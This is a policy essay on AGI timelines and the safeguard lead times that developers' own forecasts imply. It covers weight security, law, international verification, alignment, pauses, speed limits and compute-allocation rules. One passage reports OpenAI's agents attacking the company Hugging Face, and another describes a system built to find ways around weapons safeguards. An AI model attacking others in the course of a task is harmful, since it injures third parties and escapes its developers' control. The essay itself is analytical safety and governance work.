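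Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In May 2026 he thought it could arrive in four years or sooner and said that society had only a few years left to prepare, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By October he expected it in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory day to day. Since August he has been Alphabet's chief scientist and chair of DeepMind's board, Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports.

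The most important newer evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

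Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

### From automated research to superintelligence

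An automated researcher does not have to be a superintelligence. OpenAI's could be about as good as a competent human at AI research and worse than people at many other things. None of the developers' statements above gives a date for superintelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a company with a superhuman AI researcher would use it to build better AI and so quickly reach superintelligence. He also quotes the AI Futures team's estimate of a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI could arrive within months of the superhuman researcher. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, personally puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). But Mother Jones reports that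 even in the AI safety community, most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

Anthropic describes a future with a longer gap, in which AI does most of the work of AI development but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. It thinks current evidence points towards this future. Speeding up one step then makes another step the bottleneck, as Anthropic found when its staff could not review code as quickly as AI wrote it. In a further scenario, AI builds its own successors, and the pace is limited only by computing power and the discovery of better methods. OpenAI says it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and that its reports do not mean it intends to pursue full RSI.

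The gap could therefore be anything from a few months to many years. A two-year gap is longer than the AI Futures forecast suggests, so assuming one is fairly generous to people who want to wait. With that gap, superintelligence would arrive in March 2030 if OpenAI meets its goal.

### The consistency argument

Critics can use these dates to argue that a developer's preparations do not fit its expectations:

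1. The developer expects a milestone by date $N$.
2. Safeguard $S$ must work by the time the milestone arrives.
3. $S$ takes time $L$ to build.
4. Today is later than $N - L$.
5. Nobody began building $S$ by $N - L$.

Work on $S$ is then overdue, and the developer must move $N$ if it wants $S$ to be ready in time.

The first premise is an empirical claim about what the developer believes, so the argument works even if the milestone does not arrive on time. A developer that expects the milestone should prepare for it. If the developer gives only a probability, the conclusion weakens in proportion. By Clark's estimate, a safeguard finished in January 2029 has about a 60 percent chance of being late.

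The third and fifth premises are also empirical, though outsiders often cannot see what a company has begun. The fourth can be calculated once the others are settled.

The second premise is partly empirical and partly a judgment about how much risk to accept. It is strong for weight security, because thieves would have more reason to steal a model that can do AI research. For alignment, it depends on how the developer uses the model. Clark points out that an alignment method that is 99.9 percent accurate in each generation would be about 95 percent accurate after 50 generations and 61 percent after 500. His calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors as they accumulate. A developer that has people check the work between generations could tolerate a weaker method for a while. An international treaty might not have to work until superintelligence is close.

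A developer can also tie a safeguard to a condition instead of a date. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If she is right, any safeguard the policy requires at that threshold is due now, whatever happens in March 2028.

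Anthropic makes a similar argument about verification. It notes that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build and adds, "We don't have that long."

### Which safeguards are overdue?

The table gives the latest start date for each safeguard, using a short and a long estimate of its lead time.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Latest start for an automated researcher in March 2028 | Latest start for superintelligence in March 2030 |
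|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security (SL5), short | 2 years | March 2026 | March 2028 |
| Weight security (SL5), long | 4 years | March 2024 | March 2026 |
| Binding law, short | 1 year 5 months | October 2026 | October 2028 |
| Binding law, long | 5 years 3 months | December 2022 | December 2024 |
| International verification, short | 1 year | March 2027 | March 2029 |
| International verification, long | 5 years | March 2023 | March 2025 |
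| Alignment, short | 1 year | March 2027 | March 2029 |
| Alignment, long | 4 years | March 2024 | March 2026 |

The short estimate for a law covers only the time in Illinois between the governor's signature and the start of the duty, while the long one covers the whole process for the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The verification figures cover equipment but not negotiations. Nobody has measured a lead time for alignment, so its row is based on opinion, using the shorter of the two slowdowns that Amodei thinks would help greatly and the four years OpenAI gave itself in 2023.

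As of December 2026, every safeguard in the column for March 2028 is either overdue or due within three months. Security is overdue even on the short estimate. Nevo proposes a national effort of two to three years. If it began now, it would end between December 2028 and December 2029, nine to 21 months after OpenAI's date.

If superintelligence arrives in 2030, all four safeguards are overdue on the long lead-time estimates and none are on the short ones. If superintelligence follows the automated researcher by only a few months, though, the due dates are close to those for March 2028.

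The table applies only to work that nobody has started, and work on SL5, the EU's rules and alignment is already under way. But the SL5 Task Force does not expect its early start to be enough unless developers change their approach.

The table leaves out Gan's estimate of at least 17.2 months for alignment because that period starts only once AI has automated software engineering. The AI Futures Project has a similar milestone, the "automated coder", which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. An automated coder would have had to exist by October 2026 for Gan's 17.2 months to end by March 2028, but in that month OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If one arrives in June 2027, the 17.2 months end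 in November 2028.

### Slower forecasts

Many forecasters expect AI to develop much more slowly than its developers expect. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median forecast for its arrival is 2050. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

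Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a less demanding milestone, "weakly general AI", in its July 2026 list of questions on AGI. Both forecasts are older than METR's report on Anthropic. Neither is for an automated AI researcher, which could come earlier because it does not have to be good at every occupation.

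The institute's 2050 is a median date that assumes AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80 percent, the chance by 2050 is only about 40 percent. A steady chance of about 2.1 percent a year would match both figures almost exactly. On that assumption, there would be a 10 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2031. Under the quantile rule, this is the date to plan around if being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early.

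The next table repeats the calculation with these dates. The last column is an illustration because it assumes the chance is the same every year, and the experts may not think so.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Metaculus median, October 2032 | Expert median, end of 2050 | Illustrative 10 percent date, end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security (SL5), short | 2 years | October 2030 | December 2048 | December 2029 |
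| Weight security (SL5), long | 4 years | October 2028 | December 2046 | December 2027 |
| Binding law, short | 1 year 5 months | May 2031 | July 2049 | July 2030 |
| Binding law, long | 5 years 3 months | July 2027 | September 2045 | September 2026 |
| International verification, short | 1 year | October 2031 | December 2049 | December 2030 |
| International verification, long | 5 years | October 2027 | December 2045 | December 2026 |
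| Alignment, short | 1 year | October 2031 | December 2049 | December 2030 |
| Alignment, long | 4 years | October 2028 | December 2046 | December 2027 |

No work is overdue under either median date, and a developer planning around 2050 could wait until 2045 to start any of it. But for a law that takes as long as the EU's to be ready by the 10 percent date, work on it had to start three months ago, and work on the slowest kind of verification has to start now. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 can therefore still have good reason to begin the slowest work in 2026.

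The result depends on how likely the experts think AGI is in the next few years, which can't be determined from their median. If they thought AGI was almost impossible before 2040, even the slowest safeguard could wait until the mid-2030s. Anyone who cites a late median as a reason to wait should also give the date by which they see a 10 percent chance of AGI.

The same holds for people with early forecasts. If Clark's 30 percent for 2027 is spread evenly over the year, his 10 percent date is the end of April 2027. His median, worked out the same way, is the end of August 2028. Work on a safeguard that takes one year would have to start within eight months to be ready by the median date, but would have to have started eight months ago to be ready by the 10 percent date.

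Forecasts can also shorten faster than developers can build safeguards. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. A developer that shared his forecast and needed three years to build a safeguard would have thought in August that it could start in 2027, but by November it would have concluded that it should have started in 2024.

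A developer can plan for an early date without being sure of it. Mowshowitz warns that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027. A safeguard that a developer can keep in reserve for years avoids both problems better than a promise or pause that people would abandon after a false alarm.

### Are the dates only targets or marketing?

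OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal, and companies often miss their goals. Developers also have reasons to exaggerate. As 新智元 points out, OpenAI published its June plan on the day it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, Tom's Hardware asks whether Anthropic's essay was "marketing hype". Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide.

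If a developer does not believe its own date, the first premise is false and the consistency argument fails. The developer could say so, but it would then have to correct what it has told investors and the public, and explain why it spends so heavily on reaching the milestone. A company trying to build something by a certain date should prepare for the possibility that it succeeds.

Outside forecasters provide some independent support for the dates, but less than the same number of unconnected forecasters would, because many of them know each other and several changed their forecasts in response to the same METR report. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

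The developers' dates matter even to a sceptic who has little trust in them. Suppose the sceptic thinks the developers have a one in five chance of being broadly right, and that if they are, there is an even chance of an automated researcher by March 2028. That alone gives a 10 percent chance of one by then. On the nine-to-one assumption, the sceptic should use the same need date as someone who accepts OpenAI's timeline.

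### Can developers move the need date?

Developers can give themselves more time by slowing down, and some of their leaders want to. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman said it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

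This accepts the argument, since its conclusion allows for moving $N$. For SL5 work begun in December 2026 to finish first, OpenAI would have to delay the automated researcher until December 2028 on the short estimate or December 2030 on the long one, which is nine months to two years and nine months after its goal. The pauses so far have been far shorter. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

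A pause that covers only one model may gain less time than it seems. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Work on weaker models probably advances the frontier less, so these figures do not measure how much time OpenAI gained. But they suggest that a pause needs rules for how the freed computing power is used.

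A joint slowdown would gain more, but it depends on international verification, whose lead time is listed in the table. Anthropic calls a pause by a single company "achievable immediately" but says it would accomplish much less. A developer that counts on postponing the need date therefore has to start building verification early or persuade its rivals to accept simple inspections.

### Will the lead times shrink?

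AI may shorten some lead times, and METR's estimate suggests that it is already speeding up research at Anthropic. A two-year security effort begun in December 2026 would finish by March 2028 only if AI cut the time by more than a third, to 15 months. If AI halved the time needed for half of the work, the effort would take 18 months and finish in June 2028, three months late. With the same speedup, a four-year effort would miss the date by much more.

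Anthropic itself expects some steps to stay slow, noting that more intelligence cannot "hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

### Is a whole plan overdue?

The consistency argument applies to each safeguard separately. It can show that a developer should already be designing secure data centers without showing that the developer should have chosen an alignment method or settled the terms of a treaty. It also doesn't show that every late safeguard is useless, since security work finished a year after the automated researcher arrives could still be ready before superintelligence.

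Demis Hassabis argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better, and says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Yet he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. If legislators take as long as the EU did, a law they propose in December 2026 will not be enforceable until March 2032. Even a law signed today would not take effect until May 2028 if it had the same delay as the Illinois law.

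He could be right that detailed rules written now would be bad, but his own dates leave little time to learn how to write better ones and put them into force. His objection doesn't apply to hiring the staff who would enforce the rules.

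## Committing to parts of a plan and leaving the rest open

Developers and governments could start the parts of a plan that take longest, decide in advance what should trigger the later parts, and leave the choice of methods open until they know more. This is a middle position between adopting a whole plan now and waiting to adopt anything.

A developer can commit to a plan in stages, conditionally, or in full. In a staged commitment, the developer pays for only the next step and decides about the following one afterwards. For example, it could prepare for SL5 now and decide later whether to begin the six months of activation. A conditional commitment fixes today what the developer will do if a particular event occurs, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability. A full commitment covers every step, whatever people learn along the way.

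### When rivals do not stop

The hardest test for any of these would come if a model reached the point where its developer had planned to stop and the developer's rivals carried on.

If rivals continue development, a developer that has made only staged commitments can continue too without breaking a promise. Its secure data centers still protect its weights, perhaps from those same rivals. But when its executives are under the most pressure to continue, they have to decide whether to stop.

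A full commitment would make American AI developers stop, perhaps for little benefit. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. After that, the pause would restrain only the United States, so legislators would be tempted to repeal a law requiring it as soon as the law began to have an effect.

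A developer that makes a conditional commitment to stop has to stop alone if the condition doesn't mention rivals. If the condition requires rivals to stop first, the developer can continue for as long as any rival does. The software blog techtrenches.dev makes this complaint about the joint pause that Anthropic endorsed in June, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

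How long a developer would be willing to stop alone depends partly on how much safer it thinks it is than its rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a company that expects an 80 percent chance of success if it moves quickly and 60 percent if a rival does. Leaving the race would then cost 20 points. But suppose that a short delay raises the company's own chance to 84 percent and carries a risk $p$ that a rival takes the lead for good. The overall chance of success is then

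$$0.84(1-p) + 0.60p = 0.84 - 0.24p,$$

so the delay is worthwhile if $p$ is below one in six. A company with a lead of a few months can probably keep $p$ that low for some weeks, but not for years. A promise to delay briefly is therefore easier to believe than a promise to stop for as long as necessary.

A conditional commitment is also stronger if it covers what to do both when the condition is met and when it isn't. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. Even people who disagree with both parts of this plan can see what a government that adopted it would do if China kept going.

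Anthropic's position is less clear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that it is impossible.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has already faced a version of the hard case. Its old pledge to pause applied regardless of what its rivals did. Two of the reasons GovAI gives for Anthropic dropping the pledge are the fear of falling behind and the incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

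These faults need different remedies. A developer can deal with the first by promising only what it could do even if its competitors didn't, or by supporting a law that binds them too. Neither would remove the temptation to interpret test results generously, so someone outside the company has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A strong objection to dropping the pledge is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing. If a company withdraws the promise because they are racing, it gave little protection, and people have less reason to believe the next one. But keeping the pledge could also have done harm. Anthropic might have kept it in name only, by never declaring that a model had crossed the threshold. Withdrawing it openly at least lets others plan without relying on it.

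The new policy relies partly on dated goals that Anthropic can reach without stopping. In February 2026, the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that would find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

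Anthropic keeps a public archive of goals it has completed or changed, so outsiders can see when it changes one. But the company decides for itself whether it has met a goal, and this one did not require it to give up any advantage over rivals. Meeting it is weak evidence of whether the company would keep a promise that required such a sacrifice.

### Rules chosen before the facts are known

A government that commits to a rule now may later find it doesn't suit the facts. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for rules that work reasonably well however the facts turn out. Their model has a regulator and one firm, which may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks.

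In each period, the regulator works out the scale $\bar\ell_t$ it would choose on public evidence if it controlled the technology itself. The firm can choose any scale $\ell_t$ up to that limit free of charge, but cannot go beyond it:

$$\text{penalty}_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_t \le \bar\ell_t \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. Good news can raise the limit, but bad news can only leave it unchanged, because nobody in the model can undo the technology.

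To see why such a limit works, suppose that scaling up brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 2 if it is dangerous. The firm gets the whole gain but bears only half of the loss. Scaling up is then worthwhile for society if the probability of safety is above two thirds, but worthwhile for the firm if that probability is above one half. Based on public evidence, the probability is 0.7, so the regulator allows the firm to scale up. If the regulator made the decision for the firm, society would gain 0.1 on average.

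Now suppose the firm runs private tests that have a 60 percent chance of raising its estimate to 0.9 and a 40 percent chance of lowering it to 0.4. The firm holds back after bad results, so society's average gain rises from 0.1 to 0.42. If the tests were instead equally likely to move the estimate to 0.6 or 0.8, the firm would scale up either way and society's average gain would stay at 0.1. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so whenever it chooses to go slower than the limit, the slower pace is also better for society.

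Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the plain speed limit. Some other rules give the same guarantee at the start, such as one that rewards the firm for going up to the limit. But the regulator would later want to remove that reward, because it discourages useful caution. The plain speed limit is the only one of these rules that the regulator never has a reason to replace, a property known as time-consistency.

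Anthropic's pledge lacked something like this property, since by 2026 the company no longer wanted to follow the rule it made in 2023. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic was regulating itself and the model includes no rivals. Still, the result suggests that a government should commit to a procedure for adjusting a limit as evidence arrives, instead of fixing the limit far in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature.

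Their results still hold if people use the extra time to build institutions or do safety research, which connects the speed limit to lead times. But they leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it, and governments take years to put those parts in place.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a more specific rule, which fixes how a developer divides its computing power. In the paper's scenario, a developer going at full speed uses 50 percent to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A regulator can move computing power to safety as long as customers lose no more than a set amount of service.

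The regulator has to choose a rule before it knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in, for example, how productive the research is and whether its lessons carry over to stronger models. For each one, Gan measures the regulator's regret, which is the probability of catastrophe under the rule it chose minus the probability under the rule it would have chosen if it had known the facts. The regret is at most 0.28 percentage points in ten of the 13.

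In the other three cases, safety research also makes models more capable. The developer then advances faster than the regulator expected and customers lose less, so the regulator could have demanded more safety work. The worst-case regret is 5.9 points at the budget Gan uses for the main comparisons, if customers can use the freed computing power once development ends. The regulator would avoid that regret by knowing in advance whether safety work has this side effect, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

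If the danger continues after the period in the model ends, the same rule leaves a 99.25 percent probability of catastrophe. Its regret is small only because the alternatives are almost as bad. Gan also compares each fixed split only with other fixed splits and does not consider changing the split later.

That option is valuable. With the usual assumptions about safety research, the best fixed split gives safety 14.8 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57.7 percent. A rule that gives safety 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent once AI reaches a set level of capability, lowers it to 52.1 percent for the same loss of service. Using 12 stages instead of two lowers it only to 51 percent. In this model, a regulator gets most of the benefit from one well-chosen condition written down at the start.

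Gan does not model how a rival would respond, so neither this result nor the speed limit solves the hard case.

### What developers did in autumn 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will wait longer if its security and alignment are not good enough by January.

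Anthropic decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and delayed training it, which is close to what the dropped pledge would have required. But the company was not obliged to delay, and it chose the length of the delay itself.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

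Another of his proposals would let the authorities block a model that reached a given level of capability without safeguards to match. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

In a statement published the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI also proposed a series of capability thresholds, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The proposal fits the middle position well because developers could meet the standard with different technical methods, but it gives no numbers for the thresholds.

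OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct word in a passage of $n$ words a probability $p_i$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. Perplexity is easy to publish, but later training could make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

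A step can be expensive to take and still be easy to reverse. The table separates the two costs.

| Step | Cost of taking it | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying pretraining | Six weeks or more of progress | Almost none, since training can start at any time |
| 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capability research | Some loss of trust |
| Pausing general releases | Lost sales | Almost none |
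| Moving staff to safety and security | Slower capability research | Weeks or months of disruption |
| Restricted computing clusters | Engineering work and less convenient research | Developer cannot recover the work |
| Publishing perplexity figures | Rivals learn how fast OpenAI is advancing | OpenAI can stop, but cannot take back old figures |
| OpenAI's thresholds and limits | Little until someone sets numbers | A public correction |
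| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Two to three months for each new frontier model | A new law |

Nobody has yet taken the steps that would be hardest to reverse. Even the proposed law is easy to change while it remains a proposal. In October, according to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would have overridden some state rules on AI safety, but in November Amodei wanted federal law to let states go further in most areas.

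Anthropic's 14-day wait is best seen as a pilot. It lets the company practise, which is partly why Lifland values it. Anthropic could learn more from the wait by saying in advance which results would lead the company to lengthen or drop it.

The wait may also gain more time than the longer delay to pretraining, because it applies to every new frontier model and interrupts the process by which each one speeds up work on the next. The delay to pretraining happens only once, and other research continues during it. Lifland estimates that using the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

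The proposed legal wait would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. An SL5 effort begun in December 2026 would miss OpenAI's target date by nine months or more, and a two-month delay would make up only a small part of that. A waiting period can help a developer study a new model, but it is too short for building a data center.

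### What outsiders can check

techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. In another comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

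There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even techtrenches.dev accepts that the company moved something. Another commenter expects an employee would speak out if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. These points make an outright lie unlikely, but they do not show how much the company lost by delaying.

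The 14-day wait is harder to check. Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, and the company decides what counts as that work and what counts as capability research. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the wait or publishing a log of how staff used the model. The blog also quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

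Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could fill much of this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let them in, and they could compare training dates and computing logs with the company's announcements. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing good things but have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless someone can act on a bad result.

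Rivals have the same difficulty as the public. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If developers cannot see each other slowing down, a promise that depends on rivals may fail even when the rivals are keeping their side of it. Better checks would therefore make conditional commitments easier to keep as well as to believe.

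### Plans that people have already written

Some people have written detailed plans without first settling how to align superintelligence. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A depends on the two governments reaching and keeping a deal, and on dangerous AI needing a lot of computing power. One critic in the online discussion of the plan expects researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centers much less useful. He wants governments to restrict what researchers can publish. Another commenter warns that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

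Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better methods, and another commenter thinks about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on computing power. But the plan lets the world's supply of computing power keep growing, so a sudden breakthrough could be more dangerous than under a plan that limited the number of chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI, takes a stricter approach. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

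The drafters think this would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but that new methods, more widely available chips or AI that speeds up its own development could make it inadequate. The limit on training shows how quickly that might happen. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations in two years would match one that takes $8 \times 10^{24}$ today, about twice the $4 \times 10^{24}$ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The treaty's research restrictions should slow this trend, and its members could lower the limit, but only once the treaty is in force.

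Both plans specify who must stop and how others would check, but leave open how researchers will eventually align superintelligence. They show that it is not too early to write a detailed plan for stopping and checking. Such a plan could still turn out to be wrong, since each one rests on assumptions that a single discovery could overturn. But those assumptions are clear enough for critics to find, and a government could watch for signs that they are failing.

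### Whether the parts need a whole

Some parts of a plan, such as weight security and trained inspectors, are useful whatever happens to the rest.

Other parts of a plan achieve little alone. A 14-day wait improves safety only if someone uses the time to test the new model and has the authority to extend the wait if the results are bad. A capability threshold is useful only if the required safeguards are ready when a model reaches it, so whoever sets the threshold also needs to know how long those safeguards take to prepare.

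Parts of a plan can also compete for the same resources. A developer that decides to spend more computing power on safety has to take it from its customers or from capability research. Gan finds that, for a modest increase, the better source depends partly on the share of computing power that already goes to research. In the main version of Gan's model, capability research is the better source if that share is above about 64 percent. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that slowing capability research is the better choice, but it is not conclusive because the figure includes free users and internal use. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not cover this choice.

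A developer can deal with these links without choosing every method in advance. For each part of the plan, it could write down who is responsible, the latest start date, what has to be ready first, what will trigger the next step and what it will do if its rivals carry on. It could leave the alignment method blank for now and set a deadline for choosing one.
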